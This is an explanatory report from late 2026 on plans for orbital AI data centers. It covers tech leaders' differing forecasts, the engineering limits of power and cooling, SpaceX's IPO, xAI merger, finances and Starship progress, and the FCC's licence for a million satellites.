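# Data centers in space: how Musk, Bezos, Altman and Nvidia divided in 2026

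## What the technology leaders said, and what an orbital data center is

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, that carries AI chips, powers them with sunlight and exchanges data with the ground. As of December 2026 nobody has built a large one, though a few companies have flown small computers. The idea began to matter to ordinary investors on April 1, 2026, when SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, filed confidentially with the US securities regulator for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. Lipschultz and Ludlow (2026) reported in *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO ahead of AI rivals* that the company could seek a valuation above $1.75 trillion and raise as much as $75 billion. The record at the time was the $29 billion Saudi Aramco raised in its 2019 listing.

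A confidential filing lets the regulator comment on a draft before the public reads it, so in April outsiders could not see how much of that valuation depended on computing in orbit. They had reason to think much of it did. SpaceX had recently merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, and in late January it had asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million satellites for AI computing.

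Thomas's *Tech billionaires want to put data centers in space*, published by Business Insider on April 3, described a split among the industry's leaders. Musk and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, were pursuing the idea. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was among its critics. Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, had begun offering computers for satellites two weeks before the filing and belonged to neither group.

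Most of these remarks predate SpaceX's filing for a stock market listing, one of them by six months. The speakers made them on quite different occasions, not as part of a debate about the listing.

### The remarks in order

Bezos spoke first, at a technology conference in Turin on October 3, 2025. He predicted that very large data centers would be built in space within 10 to 20 years. *Data centres in space?* (Pollina and Piovaccari, 2025) quotes him as expecting to "beat the cost of terrestrial data centres" within "the next couple of decades".

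Musk made his best-known statement on January 22, 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the Forum's transcript, he told the investor Larry Fink that space would be the cheapest place to put AI "within two years, maybe three". *Even the sky may not be the limit for AI data centres* (2026), published in The Star on January 2, had quoted him as saying that space would be the cheapest way to train AI in "not more than five years". The same article still listed Altman among the idea's supporters.

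At an AI summit in Delhi in February, Anant Goenka of The Indian Express asked Altman about the plan Musk was promoting, as Heise recounts in *Sam Altman*. Altman said that orbital data centers might make sense one day but that they were "ridiculous" "with the current landscape". Most headlines included only the word "ridiculous". Gizmodo's *Heated Rivals Musk and Altman Disagree on One More Thing* gives more of the answer, including his forecast that such centers would not "matter at scale this decade". Of the four positions, only Altman's was a direct reply to Musk. It concerned Musk's plan for satellites, since the share sale was still more than a month away.

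On March 16 Nvidia (2026) announced a set of computers for use in orbit, the most powerful being the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said computing in space "has arrived", although his engineers still had to work out how to cool computers there. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Launches Space-Ready AI Platforms for Orbital Data Centers* noted that the module had no launch date.

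Some reactions to the filing came later. In May Bezos told CNBC that orbital data centers were "very realistic" but disagreed with Musk about the timing (Jain, 2026, *Jeff Bezos Backs Elon Musk's 'Very Realistic' Plan For Space-Based Data Centers*). In June Masayoshi Son joined the sceptics, arguing that computing power on Earth would decide the AI race (Stanciuc, 2026, *Masayoshi Son dismisses Musk's space data centres as an AI-race bet*). Son founded SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that is one of OpenAI's largest backers.

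### Why electricity is short, and what a gigawatt is

The argument for putting data centers in orbit starts with a shortage of electricity on Earth, where chip factories can raise their output faster than power companies can add supply. Musk said at Davos that chip production was growing exponentially while electricity supply outside China grew by a few percent a year, and that "maybe even later this year" the industry would make more chips than it could switch on.

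Public bodies also forecast that data centers will use more electricity, though their forecasts are less dramatic. *Big tech's next move is to put data centers in space* (Michigan Public, 2026), an NPR report, cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centers worldwide will roughly double their electricity use by the end of the decade, to nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. *Data centers in space* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy expects U.S. data centers to use up to 12 percent of the country's electricity by 2028.

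Because power is the bottleneck, the industry measures its largest projects by the electricity they draw. A gigawatt is one billion watts, and "a gigawatt of compute" means AI hardware that draws that much. The agency's 1,000 terawatt-hours, spread evenly over a year, come to about 114 gigawatts. An ordinary commercial data center that the NPR reporter visited in Ashburn, Virginia, fills 144,000 square feet and draws about 13 megawatts, so about 77 such buildings would draw a gigawatt. The International Space Station has the largest power supply now in orbit, and its panels yield about 100 kilowatts on average, roughly one ten-thousandth of a gigawatt.

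Data centers also face political opposition from residents in many places, who object to their demand for water and power, their noise and their effect on utility bills. Musk has added this opposition to his case for putting them in space. "The pitchfork level for data centers is pretty high," he told an investment conference in November (Rogers, 2026, *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference*).

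Musk's own remarks at Davos weaken part of the argument for orbit. He told Fink that a square of solar panels 100 miles on a side would supply the whole United States, and he blamed import tariffs for the slow pace of building. If he is right, the country has plenty of sunlight and land, but AI companies lack power that they can get approved, built and connected soon. That shortage can ease. Some companies already install their own gas turbines, and others are investing in nuclear power. Philip Johnston, who heads the orbital data center startup Starcloud, told NPR that such measures would not be enough and that within six months companies would be leaving chips in warehouses for lack of power. He sells the alternative, so his forecast needs some discounting, but it shows that the bet on orbit depends on data centers there being ready before the shortage on the ground is fixed.

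### Constant sunlight

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half. On most paths it passes through the planet's shadow on every orbit, for up to 35 minutes, and must then run on batteries or shut down. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids nearly all of this shadow. It passes close to the poles and follows the line between day and night, so the satellite always has the Sun to one side.

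If its plane stayed fixed, an orbit over the day-night line would drift away from that line as the Earth travels round the Sun. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane of the orbit. Engineers choose a tilt at which the plane turns just under one degree a day, matching the change in the Sun's direction, so the satellite stays over the day-night line all year. An orbit that turns at this rate is called sun-synchronous.

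Musk said at Davos that a solar panel in space produces at least five times as much energy as the same panel on the ground. The ratio follows from two other figures he gave there. Sunlight is about 30 percent stronger above the atmosphere, and on the ground, night, weather and the seasons cut a panel's average output to between a fifth and a quarter of its rated capacity. Multiplying 1.3 by four or five gives a ratio between 5.2 and 6.5. The gap would be smaller for panels in a desert. The claim is reasonable, but it covers only solar panels, and a satellite needs many other things that a building does not.

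### Heat

Much of the equipment in an orbital data center is there to get rid of heat. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which fans and pumped water carry away on Earth. Both methods rely on conduction, the transfer of heat between things that touch, and convection, the transfer of heat by a moving fluid. A satellite has no surrounding air or water to take the heat. Liquid can carry heat from the chips to another part of the spacecraft, but the heat can leave the spacecraft continuously only as infrared light, which is emitted by panels called radiators.

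Musk and Huang described cooling in space very differently. At Davos, Musk stressed that space in shadow is only three degrees above absolute zero and called a radiator pointed away from the Sun "a very efficient cooling system". Huang, quoted in Advanced Television's *Nvidia unveils orbital chip/computer for AI and data* (2026), described cooling as a problem: "there's no conduction, no convection, there's just radiation". Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. A radiator that faces deep space receives almost no heat back, but the amount it can shed depends on its area and temperature. Because the chips cannot run very hot, more computing requires more radiator area. Rebekah Reed, a former NASA official now at Harvard, told NPR that radiators and solar arrays on this scale require either very large satellites or very large constellations (groups of satellites that work together).

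### Training and inference

Which of those two designs makes sense depends on whether the chips are used for training or inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over weeks or months. This takes thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Each request uses one chip or a small group, and the question and answer are usually short.

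Inference therefore suits a swarm of separate satellites fairly well, since each can handle its own requests. Training does not, because satellites sharing a training job would have to pass huge amounts of data to one another, probably by laser, and over long distances even light takes long enough to slow the computation. In a project called Suncatcher, Google proposes to shorten those distances by flying 81 satellites in a very tight cluster.

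The leaders have not all been talking about the same product. In Turin, Bezos spoke of "giant training clusters", and training is a harder job than inference. Musk's forecast in The Star was also about training, but at Davos he spoke of AI in general. Nvidia advertised its module for inference, partly on data that satellites collect themselves, such as images of the Earth. That use is attractive even at high cost, because a satellite that analyzes its own images has less data to send down. However, this processing would do little to relieve the shortage of electricity on the ground.

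### Three questions that separate the positions

The four disagree less about whether orbital data centers can work than the word "ridiculous" suggests. Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'* quotes an interview in which Altman said the idea "will make sense someday". The open issue is size. Karen Howard of the US Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, told Giella that processing on a single satellite already exists, but that replacing large data centers on the ground would mean overcoming "significant engineering hurdles". Olivier de Weck, a professor of astronautics at MIT, considered a 100-megawatt center in orbit feasible, "but not next year and certainly not in three years".

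Forecasts of when orbital data centers will become cheaper than those on the ground differ widely. Musk's Davos forecast points to 2028 or early 2029. Howard expects orbital centers large enough to replace those on the ground in the mid-2030s, and Deutsche Bank, cited in CNN's *Elon Musk's bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026), expects costs to become nearly equal "well into the 2030s". Bezos predicted it would happen by about 2045, and Altman ruled out only the present decade. Sorting the leaders into supporters and opponents hides the fact that Bezos is closer to Altman than to Musk on timing. The main unknown behind all these dates is the launch price, the cost of putting one kilogram into low Earth orbit, which depends on the success of Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is still developing.

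The interests of the four differ most over who should fund satellites that compute at a loss, perhaps for many years. SpaceX turned to the stock market, and Lipschultz and Ludlow reported that it might reserve as much as 30 percent of the shares for small investors. Its rockets and Starlink internet service already earn most of its revenue, which Bloomberg Intelligence expected to approach $20 billion in 2026, so buyers would also get a working business. Nvidia is paid when it sells a computer, whether or not the satellite around it ever makes money. According to Giella, taxpayers would pay too, since large centers would need heavy federal investment in infrastructure. OpenAI needs more capacity soon and has no rocket of its own. It could let others take the early losses and rent computing in orbit later, if the price ever falls far enough.

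## SpaceX: a million satellites and a stock market listing

Elon Musk argues that orbit will become the cheapest place to run AI because electricity on Earth is scarce, sunlight in the right orbit is nearly constant, and Starship will make launches cheap. SpaceX gave figures for all three reasons in its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.

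SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of June 1, gives the figures. US electricity generation grew by 0.1 percent a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, when China's grew about twice as fast. On sunlight, SpaceX repeated the fivefold advantage that Musk had claimed at Davos. For the third step, SpaceX had only a target. It aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 percent, from a historical average of $18,500 a kilogram to $185 or less. The first version of Falcon 9, SpaceX's partly reusable rocket, had brought the cost down to about $2,700 in 2010. Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, described a more modest goal in the transcript of the August earnings call (SpaceX, 2026), a tenfold cut compared with Falcon 9, or about $270 a kilogram on the 2010 figure.

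Even if Starship meets either target, orbital data centers may not be cheaper than those on the ground. Sunlight and cheap launches lower the cost of power, but most of the money in an AI data center goes into chips. In August, Musk told analysts that SpaceX tries to have far more power and cooling equipment than its chips need, because the chips are so much more expensive than everything around them. Putting a chip in orbit adds the cost of a spacecraft without making the chip cheaper. Orbit makes financial sense only if power on the ground becomes very expensive or companies cannot get it.

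SpaceX does not seem to expect that soon, at least for itself. On the same call, Musk said that memory chips were currently the limiting factor for AI, with output growing by about 20 percent a year. He expected SpaceX to have close to 15 gigawatts of generating capacity ready on the ground by the end of 2027, but closer to 10 gigawatts of chips than 5. SpaceX was therefore planning in August for more power than its chips could use, the reverse of the shortage Musk had warned about in January.

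The argument is stronger over a longer period. In its S-1, SpaceX wrote of adding terawatts of computing a year, with the help of factories on the Moon. A terawatt is a thousand gigawatts, and no power grid could take on loads of that size every year. But demand for so much computing is uncertain, and in the prospectus SpaceX states only its belief that the demand will exist.

### Forecasts that moved closer

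In November 2025, Musk predicted that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI within five years. At Davos in January, he shortened that to two or three years, moving the latest date from late 2030 to early 2029. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*, he also predicted at Davos that there would be more AI capacity in orbit than on Earth within five years. He said solar power was "10 times cheaper" in space than on the ground because it needed no batteries. A dawn-dusk orbit does save on batteries, but the comparison holds only if launching the panels costs very little.

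The shorter forecast came as SpaceX's business was changing. Eight days after Davos, the company sent the FCC its application for the million satellites, and three days after that it bought xAI. Nothing Starship did between November and January explains the shorter forecast. The rocket had not yet reached orbit, and the version meant to carry large payloads did not fly until May.

SpaceX has also brought forward the date for its first satellites. In the S-1 it expected to begin deploying them "as early as 2028". GMT8 Press' *SpaceX plans to launch a demonstration of space AI infrastructure in 2027* (2026) relayed media reports, based on two unnamed people, that executives had told investors to expect a preliminary demonstration by the end of 2027. In August Musk said publicly that SpaceX expected to start launching the satellites in 2027. These statements are compatible if a few test satellites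 go up in 2027 and regular deployment follows in 2028. A launch date is also a much weaker claim than the one Musk made at Davos, because SpaceX can launch an AI satellite at a loss whenever it has one ready, and that would not show that orbit is cheap.

Musk's revenue forecasts have shifted in the same direction. Before the listing, SpaceX projected annual revenue of $1 trillion in 2031, and in August Musk moved the date to 2030. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, an investor newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), reported that in October he spoke of annualized revenue of $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Annualized revenue scales up revenue from a short recent period to a full year, so for a growing company it is higher than the year's actual sales.

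Musk has also spoken of launching hundreds of gigawatts of AI hardware a year. That figure needs scrutiny because it determines how many satellites and rockets SpaceX would have to build.

### The merger with xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build Grok, a family of AI models. xAI took over X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX took over xAI, paying in shares, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. The main reason he gave for the deal was computing in orbit. SpaceX had rockets, satellite factories and the Starlink network to carry data to and from the ground, while xAI had models and needed huge numbers of chips.

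The merger turned what would have been a 2025 operating profit of roughly $3.8 billion for SpaceX into the $2.6 billion operating loss shown in the prospectus. Starlink and the related internet services made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, and the rocket business lost about $0.7 billion after spending $3 billion on developing Starship. The AI business lost $6.4 billion.

AI also accounted for most of SpaceX's capital spending, taking $12.7 billion of the $20.7 billion total in 2025 and about three quarters in the first quarter of 2026. Musk gave the plan for orbital data centers as the reason for the merger, but the AI business it brought to SpaceX has so far spent almost all of this money on chips and buildings on Earth.

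### From the confidential filing to the listing

SpaceX filed confidentially on April 1 and published its S-1 on May 20, which it had to do before it could market the shares. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* reported a net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025 and another of almost $4.3 billion in the first three months of 2026. It also reported that Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. That is $15 billion a year, four fifths of SpaceX's total revenue in 2025.

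In the prospectus, SpaceX also told buyers that Musk would continue to decide any matter that needed shareholder approval. He held 85.1 percent of the votes when the filing came out. The class of shares he mostly holds carries ten votes a share, while the shares on sale to the public carry one.

SpaceX sold the shares in June at $135 each and listed them on the Nasdaq. The sale raised about $85.7 billion after costs, more than the April reports had suggested and nearly three times Saudi Aramco's record. The company was worth $2 trillion at the listing, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX then sold $25 billion of bonds, partly to repay a $20 billion bridge loan, and ended June with $100 billion in cash and securities.

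In August, after SpaceX's first results as a public company, its shares fell by as much as 11 percent and traded below $135. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* attributed the fall to capital spending, which had grown more than sixfold in a year to $18.4 billion, most of it for AI. In October the shares rose sharply after much better results, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*. Investors had worried in August about SpaceX's spending on ground-based data centers, which by October were bringing in money.

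### What SpaceX promised and what it warned of

In the S-1's summary, SpaceX told investors that its rockets and satellite factories could deploy AI satellites cheaply and quickly, "with potentially millions of satellites". It believed they would handle work such as inference at far greater scale and efficiency than data centers on Earth. The risk section is much more cautious. The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), a Reuters report on the confidential draft, had already made part of that section public in April. In it, SpaceX wrote that its plans for orbital computing "involve significant technical complexity and unproven technologies, and may not achieve commercial viability". It also warned that the harsh conditions of space could make the satellites malfunction or fail.

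The Next Web contrasted this warning with Musk's remark at Davos that AI in space was a "no-brainer", and called the difference "the gap between a pitch and a prospectus". The warning is weak evidence about the technology, because it would probably have appeared even if SpaceX's engineers were confident. US law requires a company to list its risks, and the list protects the company if shareholders sue, so lawyers have good reason to include anything that might go wrong.

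SpaceX qualified its starting date with the words "as early as." The summary of its S-1 filing gave no date by which computing in orbit would be cheaper than on the ground, although Musk had publicly named one four months earlier. SpaceX said the plan depends on its Starship rocket, which it called "the key enabler" of its long-term growth. When the S-1 came out, Starship had not yet carried a working payload to orbit.

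SpaceX said in its S-1 that it expected Starship to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, and the rocket did so in September. That gives the company's rocket schedules some credibility, but it doesn't indicate costs, since a rocket can deliver satellites on time and still be expensive.

### The satellite and the reported order for 6,000 racks

SpaceX calls its planned constellation Starmind. The first satellite design, from June 2026, is AI1. In August, Musk described the satellite as essentially an optimized version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. On the ground, an NVL72 is a rack, or large cabinet, of 72 AI chips that work together as one computer. On December 1, Nvidia announced a computer built for the satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

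Putting a whole rack on one satellite makes sense for inference. The chips that have to exchange data quickly stay within a few feet of one another, joined by cables, and 72 of them can run a large model without using other satellites. Training would still require very fast links between satellites.

Musk said SpaceX expected to install the same computer in its own data centers on Earth. He called it a radical simplification of the normal rack that would cost less and work better. This lowers the project's risk considerably, because SpaceX can install the machines on the ground and rent them out if the rockets are late.

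The number it has ordered is less certain. On November 8, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Orders 6,000 Racks for Orbital Data Center in 2027* (2026) described an order for 6,000 racks for a data center in space and a planned deployment of one gigawatt. It attributed the figures to an unnamed report. SpaceX did not mention such an order on its August call, and neither does Fortune's account of the October results, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). It is best to treat the order as a rumor until SpaceX or a major news organization confirms it.

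One gigawatt divided among 6,000 racks is about 167 kilowatts each, a plausible load for a top-end AI rack. With one rack per satellite, SpaceX would need 6,000 satellites, each with more power than the International Space Station. For comparison, Starlink, which opened to customers in 2020, had roughly 10,200 working satellites at the end of June. An order for 2027 therefore does not necessarily mean a gigawatt in orbit that year. The racks could arrive in 2027 and wait for satellites, or be installed in buildings on the ground.

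*SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) reports that the FCC licensed up to a million Starmind satellites in November. At 167 kilowatts each, a million satellites would supply 167 gigawatts of computing, well above the roughly 114 gigawatts that the International Energy Agency's forecast implies for all the world's data centers. The licence is therefore large enough for orbit to overtake the ground, as Musk predicts, if SpaceX can deploy all the satellites it allows.

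The million-satellite licence is too small for the yearly rate Musk has talked about. Launching 100 gigawatts a year, the bottom of his range, would take 600,000 of these satellites annually and use up the licence in 20 months. SpaceX would need far more powerful satellites or another licence soon after launching its first gigawatt.

### Starship in December 2026

The plan depends on Starship for everything beyond a few test satellites. SpaceX plans to recover and reuse both Starship's booster, called Super Heavy, and the upper stage that goes to orbit. SpaceX discards Falcon 9's upper stage on every flight. The current version of Starship, V3, should carry 100 metric tons to orbit when reused, compared with about 23 tons for a Falcon 9 when SpaceX recovers none of it.

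Starship reached orbit for the first time on September 28, on its 14th test flight. According to SpaceX's account, reproduced by David (2026) in *SpaceX Report*, one of the booster's 33 engines shut down during the climb, and later one of the upper stage's six engines stopped early. The other five burned longer to compensate. The upper stage then restarted a single engine, entered orbit and released 26 of SpaceX's new Starlink V3 satellites, the first useful cargo any Starship had delivered. SpaceX cut the mission short because of the engine failure.

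On the 15th flight, on November 13, SpaceX planned to catch both the booster and the upper stage with the mechanical arms of its launch tower, which it had never tried on one flight. Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reported that the upper stage reached orbit and again released 26 satellites, while the booster aborted its return and came down in the Gulf of Mexico. The booster exploded before it hit the water, according to EconoTimes' *Starship Flight 15 Catches Ship as Super Heavy Explodes Before Splashdown* (2026). The upper stage completed 14 orbits before the tower caught it the next day.

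That catch matters more for the cost of orbital computing than the lost booster. SpaceX had caught boosters before, but the upper stage is harder to save because it comes back from orbit at much higher speed and has to survive the heat. Musk had called the heat shield "arguably the single biggest problem" and said in August that SpaceX had solved it. Bringing a ship back from orbit to the tower is good evidence for his claim, but launches become cheap only when the same ship can fly again soon without much repair. The ship that SpaceX caught in November has not been back to orbit. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) counted two orbital flights in all as of December 1.

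SpaceX plans to fly far more often than it has so far. The two orbital flights were 46 days apart. In August Musk forecast at least one flight a day within about a year. He also said the 14th flight would probably take place at the end of that month, but it took place four weeks after that. Canales, who used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that took part in the case against the Starmind licence, says regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year. SpaceX expects to need thousands.

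Musk prefers to measure progress in tons carried to orbit. In August he said that Falcon rockets carry roughly 2,500 tons a year and that Starship should eventually carry more than a million. His Falcon figure is a little high, because SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, gave a total of 1,041 tons for the first half of 2026. If all 145 Starship launches carried full loads of 100 tons, they would take 14,500 tons to orbit, which is about six times what Falcon carries now but less than 2 percent of Musk's goal.

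SpaceX also needs Starship flights for its Starlink V3 satellites. Musk wants about a thousand of them in orbit by the second quarter of 2027 to improve the internet service, which would take nearly 40 launches at 26 satellites a flight. The AI satellites will therefore compete for space on the rocket with a service that already covers its costs with money from customers.

### Building on the ground in the meantime

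While it prepares for orbit, SpaceX is quickly building data centers on Earth. Its main sites are Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, and Colossus II, in Memphis and neighboring Southaven, Mississippi. It uses gas turbines to get power without waiting for the grid. Its capacity grew from 0.4 gigawatts in the middle of 2025 to 1.4 gigawatts a year later, and it expects more than 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. On the October earnings call, Musk said SpaceX could add about 10 gigawatts on the ground in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors puts the new target for the end of 2027 at 13 gigawatts or more.

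Even if the reported rack order is genuine and every rack flies in 2027, SpaceX would add about ten times as much computing capacity on the ground as in orbit that year. This is the clearest indication that SpaceX expects to do most of its computing on the ground in the near future.

Much of the capacity is for other companies. Musk expected to use perhaps 10 percent of it for training Grok, with the rest going to inference and to customers. The largest customers are Anthropic and Google, which both compete with Grok. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* calculated that their agreements could bring in more than $70 billion if they run to term. The AI business, which includes Grok and X, pushed SpaceX into a loss in 2025 but had become its largest source of revenue by the third quarter of 2026. It brought in $7.6 billion that quarter, nearly three times as much as in the second, compared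 with $5.3 billion from Starlink and related services. SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.8 billion in the third quarter.

Johnsen said in August that new computing equipment was earning back its cost in less than a year. If that is right, it weakens the case for orbital data centers for now, because a rack that could pay for itself within a year in Memphis loses much of its value if it waits six months for a rocket. SpaceX would have a financial reason to send racks to orbit only when it had no more power for them on the ground or wanted to learn how to operate them in space.

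Learning may be valuable because SpaceX has more to gain from orbital computing than anyone else. It already launches more than 80 percent of the mass sent to orbit worldwide. It would fly its own satellites at cost, while most rivals would have to buy launches, many from SpaceX. Musk said that the company charges competitors the same price as everyone else, so it would profit from their orbital data centers too. Extra flights would spread the fixed costs of Starship's factories and launch pads over more launches. A company that could add computing in orbit would also no longer have to find sites, turbines and local permits for every new gigawatt.

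Shareholders are paying for all of this in advance. SpaceX spent $10.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, $18.4 billion in the second and $19.6 billion in the third. In August Johnsen told analysts to expect spending in each of the two remaining quarters to be about the same as in the second. By October the company was forecasting $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the earnings call. That would bring the year's total to between $83 billion and $88 billion, about as much as the share sale raised. In the second quarter, the only one for which Johnsen gave the split, 86 percent went to AI computing on the ground. Investors who bought shares in June because of the orbital plan have so far mostly financed chips and turbines in Tennessee and Mississippi.

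Cape Fear Advisors estimates that reaching 13 gigawatts would cost SpaceX at least $225 billion in 2027 alone, more than twice the cash it held in June. Analysts cited by Gerut expect SpaceX's debt to rise from about $51 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. On top of these costs, deploying a million satellites would take at least $1 trillion, according to an Ars Technica estimate cited by The Next Web. That is nearly twelve times what the listing raised.

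SpaceX could withstand a delay to its orbital plans alone. The racks can work on the ground, Starship has Starlink satellites to carry, and Anthropic and Google pay for computing wherever it is. Shareholders would lose whatever part of the share price reflects hopes for Starmind, though nobody outside the market can measure that part. Weaker demand for AI would do more damage. SpaceX can charge high prices on the ground because computing is scarce, and the case for orbit depends on this scarcity lasting and getting worse. If customers stopped wanting more, the leases would shrink and SpaceX would lose its reason to build the satellites, but it would still owe the debt. The additional contracts that Johnsen announced in August, worth $6.7 billion, cover only six months.

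Musk has most of the votes, so other shareholders cannot make SpaceX keep the profitable data centers and postpone the satellites. They may also end up owning shares in a combined company, because committees at SpaceX and at Tesla, Musk's electric car company, are considering a merger.

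## The US licence for a million satellites

On November 25, 2026, the FCC approved the million AI satellites that SpaceX had applied for at the end of January. The approval is narrow despite the number of satellites, because the FCC licenses radio links and SpaceX asked for very few. The satellites are to exchange data by laser with one another and with the Starlink network, which will pass it on to ground stations. SpaceX wanted radio only as a backup, mainly for sending commands to a satellite whose lasers have failed.

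### What SpaceX asked for and what it got

The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the notice that opened the case to public comment on February 4, describes SpaceX's request to fly up to a million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometers. Some would be in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. SpaceX also asked for four waivers, which would exempt it from meeting satellite launch deadlines, posting a bond, having its request considered together with competing requests for the same frequencies, and supplying some of the technical details that applications normally include.

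The FCC granted part of the application and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute Modules* (2026). SpaceX may launch all one million satellites, but only to altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometers. It may use 18.8–19.3 gigahertz for backup signals to the ground, half the range it had requested, and 28.6–29.1 gigahertz for signals to the satellites. It must not interfere with other users of those frequencies and has no protection from their interference.

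The lower altitude limit has little effect on SpaceX's plans. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), its March 16 answer to critics, gives a sample layout of 998,240 satellites, none of them above 1,002 kilometers. Only half would be in sun-synchronous orbits. The other half would fly at an inclination of about 30 degrees and pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit, so they would not get the nearly constant sunlight on which Musk's cost argument depends.

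### Deadlines that start in 2033

SpaceX had asked the FCC not to set deadlines, but it set four. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists them. The power figures below are based on an assumed load of 167 kilowatts per satellite, which is implied by the unconfirmed report of an order for 6,000 racks.

| Deadline | Satellites required | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
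| November 25, 2033 | 1 | 0.17 megawatts |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 17 gigawatts |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 83 gigawatts |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 167 gigawatts |

SpaceX says it will start launching in 2027 or 2028, so it could be five years late and still meet the first deadline with a single satellite. The FCC seems to have set the deadlines by a standard formula, since the intervals match those that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, adopted for large constellations in 2019. The licence is therefore no evidence for or against Musk's dates.

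The later deadlines are much harder. If SpaceX only kept pace with them, it would have to launch half a million satellites in the last two years, or 250,000 a year. Regulators have cleared roughly 145 Starship launches a year so far. At that rate, each rocket would have to carry more than 1,700 satellites, each weighing no more than about 58 kilograms. The satellites are 70 to 75 meters in size, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

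SpaceX does not have to build any of this. The FCC's deadlines require a number of satellites, but no particular amount of computing or price. An operator that misses a deadline risks losing the right to launch the rest, but it can ask for more time, as Amazon did in January for its internet satellites. Even meeting the 2035 deadline would put only slightly more computing in orbit than the 13 gigawatts SpaceX reportedly aims to have on the ground by the end of 2027.

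### Collisions

Amazon and Viasat, which both compete with Starlink, asked the FCC to reject the application. Amazon argued that SpaceX was unlikely to build the constellation, but that approving it would still harm competition. SpaceX called this a contradiction, but both claims can be true, because rivals may avoid orbits that SpaceX has a licence to fill even while they are empty. The FCC's first deadline allows those orbits to stay almost empty until 2033.

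Amazon also warned of a "wall of satellites" that would get in the way of other companies' launches. SpaceX replied that its satellites would occupy only 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. It calculated this figure by adding up the volumes of imaginary tubes, one kilometer across, around every orbital path. The arithmetic is correct, but the sample layout puts all the satellites into two bands, each less than 60 kilometers thick. The tubes fill about 0.07 percent of those bands, about 15 times the share SpaceX gave.

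That is still very little, but volume is a poor measure of danger when everything moves at about 7.5 kilometers a second. In the sun-synchronous part of the layout, more than 11,000 satellites would follow a single path, about four kilometers or half a second apart. This spacing is safe as long as every satellite can steer and nothing else crosses the path. Smith also explains that a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit can cross the equator northward at either dawn or dusk. If two operators chose opposite directions at the same altitude, their satellites would meet almost head-on, at about 15 kilometers a second.

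SpaceX's best evidence is that only one of its more than 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit was inactive in March. But Starlink satellites fly low enough for air drag to bring a dead one down within a few years. Between 700 and 1,000 kilometers, a dead satellite can stay up for decades or much longer. If one in 10,000 failed there, a full constellation would include about 100 satellites that nobody could steer. SpaceX plans to check new satellites at low altitude before raising them, which should catch early faults but not later ones. In March it was still working on ways to reduce the risk from dead satellites and had not chosen its final altitudes.

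Viasat also complained about radio interference, assuming that all the satellites would transmit continuously. The FCC's conditions deal with most of this problem, because they allow SpaceX to use radio only as a backup and forbid it from disturbing other users.

### What burns up on the way down

SpaceX plans to let old satellites burn up in the atmosphere. If each lasted five years, about the design life of a Starlink satellite, a full constellation would send 200,000 a year into the atmosphere, or nearly 550 a day. Burning satellites leave particles of aluminum oxide, which scientists suspect of damaging the ozone layer. The Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the sustainable use of space, called for a "robust technical review" of this and of the many extra launches.

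SpaceX pointed out that the FCC had already considered such particles when it licensed Starlink satellites. The FCC had relied on two European Space Agency studies that found the effect negligible compared with other human activities, and a federal appeals court upheld its conclusion in 2024. Those decisions concerned thousands of satellites, so they settle little about the effect of a million. SpaceX acknowledged gaps in the science and promised to begin with far fewer satellites, measure their effect on the atmosphere and make changes before expanding.

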